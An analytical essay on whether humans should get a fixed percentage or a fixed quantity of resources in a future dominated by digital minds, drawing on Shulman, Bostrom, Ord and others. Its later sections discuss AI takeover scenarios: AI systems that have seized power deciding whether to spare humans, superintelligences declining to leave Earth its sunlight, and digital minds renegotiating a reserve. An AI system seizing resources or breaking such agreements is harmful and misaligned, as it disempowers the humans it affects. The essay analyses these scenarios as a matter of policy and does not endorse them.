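# Reserving resources for humans among digital minds: a fixed percentage or a fixed quantity?

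## What is being compared, and why would humans need a reserved share?

A reserved share is a portion of resources that a society keeps for humans in a future where digital minds make up most of the population and run most of the economy. One basic form, a fixed fraction, gives humans a constant percentage of some total, such as 0.01% of everything the world produces. The other, a fixed endowment, gives them a constant quantity, such as the Earth, or a stated amount of energy or goods each year. Only the fixed fraction yields more or less as the economy grows or shrinks, so the choice between them depends heavily on how large the economy becomes.

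### Copying and super-beneficiaries

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests that matter morally. It might be an emulation (a software copy of a particular human brain) or an artificial system that isn't copied from a human. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious and that some very different AI systems could be. They think it unclear whether present systems are conscious to any degree. The economic argument for a reserve assumes only that digital minds will one day exist in large numbers and have claims on resources that others have to take seriously, whether or not present systems are conscious.

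The number of digital minds could become large very quickly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, an earlier paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) start from the fact that anyone with spare hardware can copy software exactly. Manufacturers can keep building hardware for as long as the minds running on it earn enough to cover the cost. The population could then grow exponentially, or faster, until some other constraint stops it, and population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime.

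The same process also puts pressure on wages. If firms keep making new minds until the last one earns only what it costs to make and run, and if natural resources become scarce, pay falls toward the cost of running a digital worker. A human might well be unable to live on that wage. Computing hardware has been getting cheaper for decades, whereas a human body needs food, housing, transport and medicine. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the gap with a hypothetical energy budget that could sustain one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1.

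"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from a unit of resources than a human does. The term is a politer replacement for "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 name for a creature that gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarianism seems to demand sacrificing everyone else to it. A digital mind could be a super-beneficiary because it needs few resources to live, or because it runs fast. A mind running thousands of times faster than a brain would fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. A designer could also build minds whose pleasures never fade through boredom, or whose wishes take no resources to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, which is one of the paper's examples.

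Some of these routes rest on more disputed assumptions than others. Easily satisfied wishes count for a lot only if well-being consists in getting what one wants, and many philosophers deny that. Needing few resources to live counts on almost any view that gives digital minds moral weight. So the case for a reserve can rest on how easily digital minds can be copied and how few resources they need, and the more exotic possibilities strengthen it further.

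### Why equal division fails biological humans

Suppose a government taxes the economy and pays everyone, human or digital, the same basic income. This is a common proposal for a world where machines have taken most jobs. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the scheme, though it looks fair, would fail because digital minds can be copied. To state their argument, let F be the yearly fund, N the number of recipients, h the yearly cost of keeping a human alive and d the much smaller yearly cost of running a digital mind.

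1. Each recipient gets F/N.
2. While F/N is larger than d, every new copy brings in more than it costs to run, so nothing in the scheme discourages copying.
3. The population can therefore keep growing until F/N has fallen to d, which happens when N reaches F/d.
4. Humans can no longer live on the payment once F/N drops below h, which happens when N passes F/h. Because d is smaller than h, the population reaches this point first.

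A numerical example shows the gap between steps 3 and 4. Suppose a fund is worth ten times what the world's roughly 8.2 billion people (Census Bureau, *World Population Day*, 2026) need to survive, and a human costs 120 times as much to keep alive as a digital mind. With nine digital minds for every human, the payment just covers human subsistence. Copying can continue until there are 1,199 digital minds for every human, when a year's payment keeps a person alive for about three days. If the world starts with one digital mind per human and the digital population doubles every year, it reaches the first ratio in a little over three years and the second in a little over ten.

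Taxes on digital minds' work might make the fund grow along with the population for a while. But once wages have fallen to running costs, a new mind earns only enough to keep itself running, so it adds a claimant without adding revenue. The fund then depends on land, energy and other natural resources, which are finite. The argument is therefore fairly strong on where an equal stipend ends up but rather vague on when. Bostrom and Shulman expect the problem early. They hold that a universal safety net for digital minds would require rules on reproduction in the short run, whereas ordinary human population growth would make such rules necessary only in the very long run.

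Humans would get even less if resources were divided by benefit instead of per head. If the government spends each dollar where it does the most good, then, as Shulman and Bostrom put it, it will buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Private property offers humans only limited protection, because under one person, one vote, an enormous digital majority would also control taxes and property law.

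That leaves two remedies, which a society could combine. It could limit copying, for instance by issuing a quota of permits or by making anyone who creates a mind post a bond large enough to meet its needs. Shulman and Bostrom point out that human societies would probably do something similar if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden debris. Or it could treat humans differently from digital minds and give them a claim that doesn't depend on how many other claimants there are. A reserved share is one such claim. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this is morally uncomfortable, and they ask whether such favouritism would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They defend human privileges mostly on practical grounds, arguing that these may be a wise compromise among parties who disagree, whether or not they are ideal.

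### How much there is to divide

How much a percentage share gives humans depends a good deal on its base, the total it is taken from. The largest proposed base is accessible resources, meaning all the matter and energy that Earth-originating civilization could ever reach and use. Nearly all of these resources are beyond Earth.

It is also finite. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that anything people do today can affect only a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which holds less than 5% of the galaxies now visible. In about 150 billion years, even the nearest group of galaxies outside our own will be unreachable. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that they could change substantially if the expansion turned out not to accelerate.

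Bostrom is the usual source for the order of magnitude of the resources within reach. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reports his estimate that humanity could eventually reach 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars, which on his assumptions could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones. The digital figure is so much larger because digital minds need far fewer resources. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomy paper, gives about 2 × 10²¹ as the number of stars that a radio signal leaving Earth now would ever pass. That is 20 to 2,000 times Bostrom's estimate. A larger number is expected, because ships would travel more slowly than light and leave later.

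A total of this size makes small percentages worth discussing. Bostrom and Shulman list three minimum levels that humanity might ask for, and they consider the case for each one weaker than for the one before:

- Everybody gets at least "a fantastically good life".
- Everybody gets at least one quadrillionth (one part in 10¹⁵) of accessible resources.
- The humans already here control a significant fraction of natural resources and wealth, for example 10%.

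The first resembles a fixed endowment because it sets a standard of living rather than a share. The other two are fractions. On Bostrom's range, one quadrillionth would still give each person between 1,000 and 100,000 stars. For 8.2 billion people, that is about 0.0008% of the total.

A person may not need a thousand stars, because resources tend to have diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit benefits its owner less than the last. A thousand dollars can change a poor family's year, but a billionaire wouldn't notice it. Economists often model this by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. On that assumption, going from $1,500 a year to $15,000 improves well-being as much as going from $15,000 to $150,000, though the second increase costs ten times as much.

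A population of digital minds would not reach the same limit, or not nearly as soon. Twice the hardware can run twice as many minds, and the second batch gains as much from existing as the first did. An individual digital mind can also pay to run faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect the return on that spending to be close to proportional at first and to worsen only near the limits of the technology. So resources might lose most of their value to humans after some point but keep nearly all of it for digital minds, which is why even a split of 99.99% for digital minds and 0.01% for humans can look attractive to both sides.

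### A running example

A fixed fraction could, for example, promise humans 0.01% of world output each year. A fixed endowment could instead promise them a quantity of goods and services equal to all of today's world output every year, however large the economy grows.

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates. (The IMF's October forecast, reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), is slightly higher.) One ten-thousandth of that is $12.6 billion, or $1.54 a year for each of 8.2 billion people. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises the figure to about $2.70. The endowment comes to about $15,400 per person.

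| World output, compared with today | Fixed fraction: total for humans, in multiples of today's output | Fixed fraction: per person per year | Fixed endowment: per person per year | Endowment as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | $1.54 | $15,400 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | $1,540 | $15,400 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | $15,400 | $15,400 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | $1.54 million | $15,400 | 0.0001% |

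The table holds prices and the human population at today's levels. The population assumption doesn't affect the comparison. The Census Bureau projects a peak of 10.6 billion people in 2092, which would cut both per-person amounts by a bit under a quarter and leave the crossing point at 10,000 times today's output. Prices are a harder problem, because nobody knows what a dollar would buy in an economy a million times larger.

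In the first row, neither promise is workable. The fraction gives each person less for a whole year than the price of a loaf of bread in many countries. The endowment uses up the world's entire output, leaving nothing for digital minds or investment. At 1,000 times today's output, the endowment takes only a tenth of one percent of output, while the fraction still gives each person just $1,540 a year, a tenth of today's average output per person. Past 10,000 times, the fraction pays more than the endowment. In the last row it pays a hundred times as much, and the endowment takes almost none of the economy's output.

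How long humans would wait for the crossing point depends on growth. Output must double a little more than 13 times to reach 10,000 times today's level. That would take about 300 years at 3.1% a year, the IMF projection for 2026. An economy of fast-copying digital workers that doubled every year would get there in under 14 years. Anyone who would have to live on the fraction alone until then has good reason to care which growth rate is closer to the truth.

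A small fraction of a vast economy may be plenty for humans, and digital minds may give up little by granting it. But that fraction may lose value over time, or digital minds may be tempted to renegotiate once they hold nearly everything else.

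## Would a very small percentage make humans rich?

The idea that a tiny percentage could be enough for humans comes from three policies that Shulman and Bostrom compare:

- Humans get 100% of resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get 100% of resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources, and humans get 0.01%.

They estimate that the 0.01% split would lose almost nothing for someone who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever has it. From an ordinary human perspective, they say it may be "90+% as desirable" as humans owning everything. If so, people who don't know which side will prevail, or which side is morally right, have good reason to give up some chance of each extreme for a better chance of the split.

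Shulman and Bostrom support the 90% figure with a single clause saying that digital minds would make the world astronomically wealthy. An EA Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that this leaves the argument incomplete, because an economy can be enormously rich per person without 0.01% of it being nearly as good for humans as all of it. The critic assumes that they are relying on diminishing marginal utility, but can't be sure. The post also points to "Astronomical Waste", an earlier paper in which Bostrom was less confident that extra resources would soon stop mattering to humans, because a richer world might invent new, resource-hungry ways to live extremely well. Bostrom raised this only as a possibility, and the 90% figure is tentative too, so the papers don't strictly contradict each other. But they leave open how quickly human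 well-being levels off as resources increase, and the 90% figure depends almost entirely on that.

### Checking the 90% figure

Shulman and Bostrom's paper gives no calculation for the figure, but checking it requires only a few assumptions. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the human population stays constant and shares its resources equally, and the economy grows to the same size under either policy. Let well-being be zero at today's average consumption, so that only gains over the present count, and let G be total output as a multiple of today's.

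1. If humans own everything, their consumption rises by a factor of G, and they gain ln(G).
2. Under the split, their consumption rises by a factor of G/10,000, and they gain ln(G) − ln(10,000).
3. Dividing the gain under the split by the gain from owning everything gives 1 − ln(10,000)/ln(G).

The formula is easier to follow in powers of ten. Ten thousand is four tenfold increases, so the split always reduces humans' gain by four. If the economy has grown a millionfold, which is six tenfold increases, humans keep two of the six, or 33%.

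How high G could go depends partly on energy. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman puts present human energy use at about 10¹³ watts. Roughly 10,000 times as much reaches Earth as sunlight, and the rest of the solar system could supply about 2 billion times that amount. Together these figures give a multiple of 2 × 10¹³, which is about the Sun's output divided by present human energy use. For 10²⁰ stars as bright as the Sun, the top of Bostrom's range, the multiple is 2 × 10³³.

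The table treats output as proportional to energy and shows two alternatives to the logarithm. In the bounded case, well-being is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so it approaches a ceiling of 1. In the linear case, twice the resources are always worth twice as much.

| Output, compared with today | Roughly equivalent to | Value of the split relative to owning everything: bounded | Logarithmic | Linear |
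|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | The point where 0.01% equals today's output | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10⁶ | A millionfold larger economy | 99% | 33% | 0.01% |
| 2 × 10¹³ | All the Sun's energy | Over 99.99% | 70% | 0.01% |
| 2 × 10³³ | The energy of 10²⁰ Suns | Over 99.99% | 88% | 0.01% |

On the logarithmic assumption, the 90% claim narrowly fails even in the last row. Reaching 90% would take 40 tenfold increases, and 10²⁰ Suns fall short of that by a factor of about five million. Technology could make up the difference if each unit of energy yielded five million times as much of what people want as it does now. So 90% is near the top of what seems physically possible. It also lies in the very distant future, because most of those stars are billions of light years away.

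The choice of zero point changes the early rows considerably but barely affects the last one. If a life becomes worth living at a tenth of today's average consumption, about $1,540 a year, the logarithmic column becomes 20%, 43%, 72% and 88%. The brightness of the stars matters even less. If they were all ten times dimmer than the Sun, the last figure would fall by less than half a percentage point.

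On the logarithmic assumption, the split reduces each person's well-being by the same amount however large the economy becomes. The loss equals the difference in well-being between living on $15,400 a year and living on $154 million a year, which is four tenfold increases in income. The percentages rise only because the gain from owning everything keeps growing while the loss stays the same.

The mathematician Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objected to this reasoning in fractions when Bostrom used it for an earlier version of the compromise. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined turning nearly the whole accessible universe over to the production of pleasure while keeping "a small preserve, say the Milky Way" for humans and animals, which he described as almost as good "in fractional terms". Haggstrom replied that the choice to keep the preserve affects only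 what happens inside the Milky Way, so the pleasure elsewhere is irrelevant, just as a murderer can't plead that seven billion other people are still alive. Haggstrom was thinking of the beings who would lose out because humans kept a galaxy, though he shared Bostrom's preference for keeping it. But the objection applies equally to the human side of the bargain, because giving up something large is no easier to bear when the total is even larger.

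The Milky Way preserve is a fixed endowment. If the galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars, that is about 12 stars per person and one billionth of 10²⁰ stars. Under the logarithmic formula, it is worth 73% as much as owning everything, compared with 88% for the 0.01% split, which gives humans 100,000 times as many stars. If the formula holds at this scale, the exact size of the reserve matters fairly little.

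The 90% claim is much easier to satisfy if well-being is bounded. In the table's example, ten times today's consumption gives a person 90% of the maximum possible well-being, so the split passes 90% once the economy has grown 100,000-fold. But if the best human lives required more resources than a 0.01% share could provide, which is the worry in "Astronomical Waste", the split could still fall far short of 90%.

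### What 0.01% would buy

Shulman's energy figures also give some idea of when the share would start to make people rich. If solar panels captured 5% to 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth, they would supply about a million watts per person. If machines were as efficient as human brains and bodies, each person's million watts could power either AI labour equal to 50,000 human brains or 10,000 human-sized robots.

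But 0.01% of a million watts is 100 watts, enough to run five of those artificial brains or one robot. At $100 an hour, around the clock, the work of five such brains would cost more than $4 million a year today, though it would presumably be far cheaper in a world with trillions of them. And 100 watts is about a twelfth of the energy the average person uses now. So if humans had to live on 0.01% of an economy that stayed on Earth, they might have excellent advice but too little energy to do much with it.

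But if the economy uses the rest of the solar system and output is 2 × 10¹³ times today's, each person's share of the 0.01% is two billion times today's average. One person's share then includes about a quarter of all the energy that humanity now uses.

Shulman expects that redistribution at around today's levels could eventually support what would now count as billionaire lifestyles, and mentions $100 million a year per person as an illustration. This doesn't carry over directly to a 0.01% share, because governments already spend a large part of national output, in some places half. Providing $100 million a year per person would require an economy about 13,000 times today's size if humans received half of world output, and 65 million times today's size if they received 0.01%.

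These dollar figures assume stable prices. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) argues that food and other essentials could become so expensive that a tiny share of an astronomical output would be nearly useless.

### Wants that never level off

A person can eventually have about as much food, comfort and medical care as they can use, but some human aims have no such limit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts that self-interested wants usually level off faster than altruistic ones. But it argues that a selfish want could coherently fail to level off. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, want ever more copies of themselves, or collect galaxies just to have them. Others might want positional goods, whose value depends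 on having more or better than others, such as more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has.

Even a very weak want of this kind can invalidate the 90% figure. Suppose people have ordinary logarithmic wants plus one linear want, so weak that spending a billion times today's average income on it would add only as much well-being as multiplying ordinary consumption by 2.7. Nobody alive today would notice having it. Yet if humans owned all the Sun's energy, they would spend one part in 20,000 on ordinary consumption and everything else on the linear want. The split would be worth about 0.1% as much as owning everything, instead of 70%.

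One way to defend the figure is to score each want by how close it is to full satisfaction and give the insatiable wants no more than a tenth of the total weight. If the satiable wants level off early, the split scores about 90%. Shulman and Bostrom's phrase about an ordinary human perspective may rest on something like this, since most people care much more about their health and families than about owning galaxies. But this weighting is a decision about which wants should count, and greater wealth doesn't settle that.

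Shulman makes a similar distinction in the 80,000 Hours interview. He says very few resources would be needed to give everyone now alive a high standard of living, and people would have few selfish uses for a galaxy so remote that nobody who went there could return. Other aims would matter more at that distance, including having many descendants, protecting nature or beauty, and making the universe better from an impartial point of view. Shulman expects politics to settle some of these claims, since people vote for far more redistribution through taxes than they give to charity.

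Having a large family is the most ordinary of these aims. At today's average consumption per person, 0.01% of the Sun's output could support two billion times the present population. Growing by 1% a year, humans would reach that number in about 2,150 years. With all of the Sun's output, they could keep growing for only about 930 more years. A person who measures success by the number of descendants would still see the split as a 10,000-fold loss, but steady population growth would exhaust either reserve fairly soon by historical standards.

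The wish to do good on a large scale also has no natural limit, but it may not conflict with the split. A human who wants as many happy lives as possible would get most of them from the digital minds themselves. Forethought describes a similar bargain in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, utilitarians get the other galaxies, and both groups end up close to their ideal.

The same essay also gives a reason to doubt that things would go so smoothly. Two utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, or about what kind of mind produces them most efficiently. Such disagreements matter little while everyone is working to cure diseases, but they matter a great deal once a civilization can rebuild whole galaxies to an exact specification. A human with ambitious hopes for distant space might see almost no value in what digital minds chose to do there.

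Evidence on how people behave does little to settle whether their wants are unlimited. Economists often assume they are, because new wants replace those that people have satisfied. Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, call the evidence for this sparse. They reanalysed a representative US dataset of 11,865 people that spans 16 years, and they argue that earlier work found insatiable wants in it because it used highly selective subsets.

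Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Perhaps they don't give more because they keep finding other uses for money, or perhaps they simply like to hold it. Nobody has ever had an income two billion times today's average, so both the logarithm and the ceiling are extrapolations far beyond any data.

### How much should humans ask for?

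Bostrom and Shulman propose three minimum levels for humanity, which suit different views about human wants. One is enough to give everyone a "fantastically good life". The cost of this depends on technology and on what people need, and a bigger economy doesn't by itself raise it. They expect advanced AI could bring perfect health, extreme longevity, enhanced minds and virtual experiences nobody has had before. If human wants level off, this minimum would give people nearly everything they could use.

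Providing for humans could still become expensive if it includes the option of "posthuman" development, as it does for Bostrom and Shulman. A human who moved onto computer hardware could, like any digital mind, pay to run faster and so get more subjective years of life. Even someone who had wanted little might then have a use for almost any amount of resources.

The other two minimum levels are fractions of the total, so they do rise with it. One quadrillionth per person comes to about 0.0008% for today's population, roughly a twelfth of the 0.01% in the split. The figures in the last column of the table come from applying the logarithmic formula to 10²⁰ stars, assuming that humans divide their share equally.

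| Guarantee | Form | Humanity's share | Stars per person | Value relative to owning everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fantastically good life for everyone | Standard of living | Depends on its cost | Depends on its cost | Depends on its cost |
| One quadrillionth each | Fraction per person | 0.0008% | 1,000 to 100,000 | 85% |
| The split | Fraction for humanity | 0.01% | 12,000 to 1.2 million | 88% |
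| 10% for the humans already here | Fraction for humanity | 10% | 12 million to 1.2 billion | 97% |

If every person, including each newcomer, receives a quadrillionth of all resources, humanity's total share rises with its population. It would reach about 0.0011% at the Census Bureau's projected peak of 10.6 billion people, and 100% at a quadrillion people. If humanity instead receives a fixed 10% collectively, each person's part shrinks as the population grows. The per-person promise is far more generous to people who want many descendants, so digital minds would probably insist on a cap.

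Bostrom and Shulman suggest that past generations might deserve something too, very plausibly more than 1% of humanity's allocation. They think it is at least arguable that the dead can benefit, for instance if someone carries out their wishes or builds replicas of them. Under the split, 1% of humanity's allocation is one millionth of all resources. Setting it aside would barely affect the living on the logarithmic measure, and would give the dead between a trillion and 100 trillion stars.

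Bostrom and Shulman consider the case for 10% the weakest of the three, and the logarithmic figures support them. Going from one quadrillionth each to a collective 10% multiplies human holdings about 12,000 times but adds only 12 percentage points on the logarithmic measure. For a person whose wants are linear, the larger holdings are worth 12,000 times as much. Humans who insist on 10% therefore need to argue that their insatiable aims deserve weight, and to make that argument to digital minds who have insatiable aims of their own.

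## What would the reserved share cost digital minds?

Digital minds would judge any of these requests partly by how much they would have to give up, which looks very different as a proportion and as an amount. A reserve of 0.01% takes one ten-thousandth of what digital minds could otherwise have. But if accessible resources could support 10⁵⁸ digital lives, as Bostrom estimated, the same reserve rules out 10⁵⁴ of them, about 10⁴³ times the number of people who have ever lived.

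The figure of 10⁵⁸ lives is based on computing power. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, which reproduces the passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes the computing power available from collectors that capture most of a star's energy and multiplies it by the number of stars within reach. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the same chapter, puts the total at 10⁸⁵ operations or more. Dividing 10⁸⁵ by 10⁵⁸ gives 10²⁷ operations per life, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second for a century. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, stresses that Bostrom was estimating how many people could exist, not how many to expect.

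### One ten-thousandth, or 10⁵⁴ lives

Ord makes a good case for thinking in proportions when he asks how soon a civilization should set out for distant galaxies. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, but that is only one part in 5 billion of what is reachable now. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

The same reasoning applies to a reserve that secures something in return, such as human cooperation or a lower risk of war. Suppose digital minds have a 50% chance of a flourishing future without a deal. A total utilitarian, who judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, should accept a 0.01% reserve if the deal raises that chance above 50.005%. A proportion is also a more reliable measure of the loss when nobody knows the total. Newberry's own estimate of the expected number of future lives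 is about 10³⁰, and 0.01% of that is 10²⁶. The number of lives at stake differs by 28 orders of magnitude between the two estimates, but the reserve is the same percentage of the total in both.

The case for counting lives becomes much stronger once digital minds are secure and no longer benefit from the reserve, because a total utilitarian then has only the benefit to humans to weigh against the loss. Bostrom estimates that 10³⁵ biological human lives are possible, so 0.01% of resources would support 10³¹ of them, with 10²³ digital lives forgone for each. That ratio is probably far too high, because the biological estimate assumes that people live on the surfaces of planets and leave most of each star's energy unused. Bostrom thought space habitats could raise the biological estimate by many orders of magnitude. But even at the ratio of 120 to 1 in Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical energy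 budget, a total utilitarian would give the resources to digital minds.

The loss has a different weight under other moral views, and under some it has none. On a strict person-affecting view, morality concerns only the people who will exist whatever we choose, so failing to create a digital mind wrongs nobody. If humans set the reserve aside before the minds exist, the 10⁵⁴ missing lives don't count as a loss. Shulman and Bostrom point out that most people reject the strict view, since it also implies that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. The view also stops supporting the humans' case once the digital minds exist, because those minds then count too.

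On asymmetric views, creating a miserable life is bad, but the absence of a happy one is no loss. People who hold such views would worry less about the size of the reserve than about whether it makes any digital mind's life not worth living. Those who care about property rights would ask who originally owned the resources, since keeping one's own possessions takes nothing from anyone else. Those who care about fairness to individuals would look at how much the worst-off mind gives up. A mind that loses its life loses just as much whether it is one in ten thousand or one in a trillion, and Haggstrom made a similar argument about the Milky Way preserve.

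Digital minds might also use either measure in their own decisions. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) argues that even very slight concern for humans could be enough for AI systems that had seized power to spare them, because doing so would take such a small fraction of their resources. A commenter objects that if saving the Earth means giving up one galaxy, the AI still loses an entire galaxy, however many others it has. The commenter compares this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replies that he means a kind of concern that works like a budget share, so that someone who turns out to be richer than expected still spends a billionth of the total on it. Both kinds of preference are coherent, and humans have some of each, but only minds with the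 budget-share kind would see a fixed fraction as a small sacrifice.

### When every mind has barely enough

Digital minds may have no spare income to absorb even a 0.01% loss. If copying continues until each new mind earns only its running costs, population growth makes claims for support "effectively insatiable", as Shulman and Bostrom put it. Let R be total resources, d the yearly cost of running one mind and f the fraction reserved for humans.

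1. Without a reserve, the population grows until it reaches R/d.
2. With a reserve in place from the start, it stops at (1 − f)R/d. The other fR/d minds never exist, and those that do exist are no worse off.
3. If humans claim the reserve after the population has already reached R/d, the existing minds have only (1 − f)d each, which is less than they need.

With a trillion digital minds and a 0.01% reserve, in the second case 100 million minds that could have existed are never created. In the third case, 100 million minds have to be switched off, or all trillion have to run slightly slower. If the cut were shared evenly, each mind would lose about 53 minutes of running time a year, which seems a small loss. But in a market, the minds that earn least would be switched off first, and Shulman and Bostrom already expect obsolete minds to be erased very often under economic pressure. Such a mind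 could be mature, only weeks old and capable of living for centuries. They suggest that this could give it an especially strong claim to resources that would extend its life, and a human reserve would compete directly with that claim.

A fixed endowment raises the same problem. At 120 digital minds per human, the resources that keep 8.2 billion humans alive could run almost a trillion digital minds. That number stays the same as the economy grows, whereas the number displaced by a fixed fraction rises in proportion to R.

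The subsistence objection assumes that nobody limits copying. If a quota held the digital population at a tenth of what resources could support, each mind would have ten times the resources it needs to run, and a 0.01% reserve would leave it with 9.999 times. If creators instead had to post a bond of, say, twice what a mind needs to run, the population could still grow until they had pledged all available resources. The reserve would then still reduce the number of minds, but no existing mind would be close to lacking what it needs. Someone who holds a person-affecting view would have almost no objection to that.

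A total utilitarian might find the remedy much worse than the problem, because a quota at a tenth of capacity rules out 90% of possible lives, 9,000 times as many as the reserve does. The loss shrinks if minds use their surplus to run faster, which at first gives them almost proportionally more experience. The reserve then takes 0.01% of each mind's experience, or about five subjective weeks per calendar year for a mind that experiences a thousand years in that time. The mind might well resent the loss, but it would survive. The quota would also have to hold nearly everywhere, since one region that allowed free copying could recreate the poverty.

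### The price of keeping the Earth

How much a fixed endowment would take from digital minds depends heavily on when it begins. The Earth contains nearly the whole economy today, so reserving it for humans now would leave digital minds with only some satellites and a few space probes. If the economy used all the Sun's light, reserving the Earth would take almost nothing from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, puts the Earth's share of that light at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than half a billionth. He compares sparing it to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, and argues that the man will probably refuse because a low price is no reason to pay for something he doesn't want. Whether digital minds would keep a promise to give up this share is a separate question from how much they would lose by it.

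Keeping people alive takes much less energy than keeping their planet as it is. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing food would take considerably more. Greenblatt's estimates, which he describes as "pretty low-effort notes", follow the same order. The last column converts each estimate into time, using Ord's figure of one part in 5 billion per year.

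| What survives | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost, as a share of all resources | Equivalent delay to expansion |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth, without catastrophic environmental damage | Probably less than one billionth | Less than 5 years |
| Humans in physical form, perhaps in shelters | Probably well below one billionth | Probably less than a month |
| Humans only as uploads (emulations of their brains) | About one trillionth, possibly less | About 2 days |

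The upload option takes few resources partly because it may not deliver what people want. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person didn't consent and wouldn't accept it on reflection. If an endowment promised only "survival", digital minds could fulfill it with uploads and save perhaps 99.9% of the resources needed to preserve the Earth, but many humans would regard this as a massacre.

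### Sunlight and heat

In *Welfare Biology and AI*, Drescher (2026) works out what would happen to the Earth if nobody reserved sunlight for it. She uses a 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which machines take Mercury apart to build a swarm of mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Each batch of mirrors powers the next round of construction, and the project takes 31 years. Because growth is exponential, people on Earth would notice nothing for the first 27 years and would lose a few percent of their sunlight in the 28th. They would lose nearly all the rest in the last two or three years, and photosynthesis would stop.

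Drescher expects the Earth's surface to freeze within months, which is doubtful. In the mirror design, about two thirds of the captured energy immediately becomes waste heat, and most of the rest becomes heat after use. Unless the swarm sent that heat or energy elsewhere, much of it would reach Earth as infrared. The planet could be dark and still fairly warm, though plants would die either way.

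She also estimates what it would cost to spare the Earth:

- Builders could leave an empty band around the swarm, so that no mirror ever crosses the line between the Sun and the Earth. She puts the cost at 0.004% of the capture area.
- Mirrors could carry thrusters and move aside as the Earth passes. She puts this at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the area, plus the cost of the thrusters.

Both figures are calculated as if the Sun were a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as the Earth. The beam of sunlight that reaches the Earth is therefore about 860,000 kilometres wide at Mercury's orbit. Allowing for this, the moving gap takes up about 0.0014% of the swarm and the empty band about 0.7%, 70 times as much as a 0.01% fraction would take. Most of the light that passes through either gap misses the Earth, so collectors farther out could recover it and bring the loss down toward half a billionth.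 But the low-loss version needs better engineering than one would expect from the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ figure, and maintenance for as long as the swarm lasts, because broken mirrors drift.

Solar collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would warm the planet without blocking its sunlight. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) considers a partial sphere of solar cells at a little over twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would generate 4% of the Sun's power and raise the Earth's temperature by less than 3°C. Humans bargaining for the Earth should therefore specify a temperature as well as an amount of light.

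### Why delay may cost more than the resources

Greenblatt thinks the main loss from keeping humans alive is probably the time it takes, and Ord's figures support this. The sunlight that reaches Earth is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the starlight in the part of the universe that humanity could affect. Delaying expansion by one second loses about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of that region, or thousands of stars. So a one-second delay loses about a trillion times as much as giving up Earth's sunlight permanently.

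Heat is one reason sparing the Earth could cause a delay. Drescher calculates that waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would warm it by about 0.7°C. That much heat is roughly 100 times the energy humanity uses now. An economy that ran on reactors and doubled every year would reach that level in under seven years, and would then have to move into space, slow down or overheat the people that sparing the Earth was meant to protect. If industry in space is ready by then, sparing the Earth would set digital minds back very little, but otherwise they would lose time.

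An endowment of goods also slows growth by using output that someone could have invested. Suppose the economy would double every year if all its output went into growth, and humans take an amount equal to today's whole output each year. If output is Y times today's when the endowment begins, it delays growth in the long run by log₂(Y/(Y − 1)) years:

- At today's output, the endowment takes everything and growth never starts.
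- At twice today's output, the delay is one year.
- At 10 times, it is about eight weeks.
- At 1,000 times, it is less than 13 hours.

A 0.01% fraction slows growth by one ten-thousandth for as long as it lasts. By the time the economy used all the Sun's energy, after about 44 doublings, the fraction would have delayed it by 39 hours. An endowment would therefore cause less delay than the fraction if it began when output was more than about 330 times today's.

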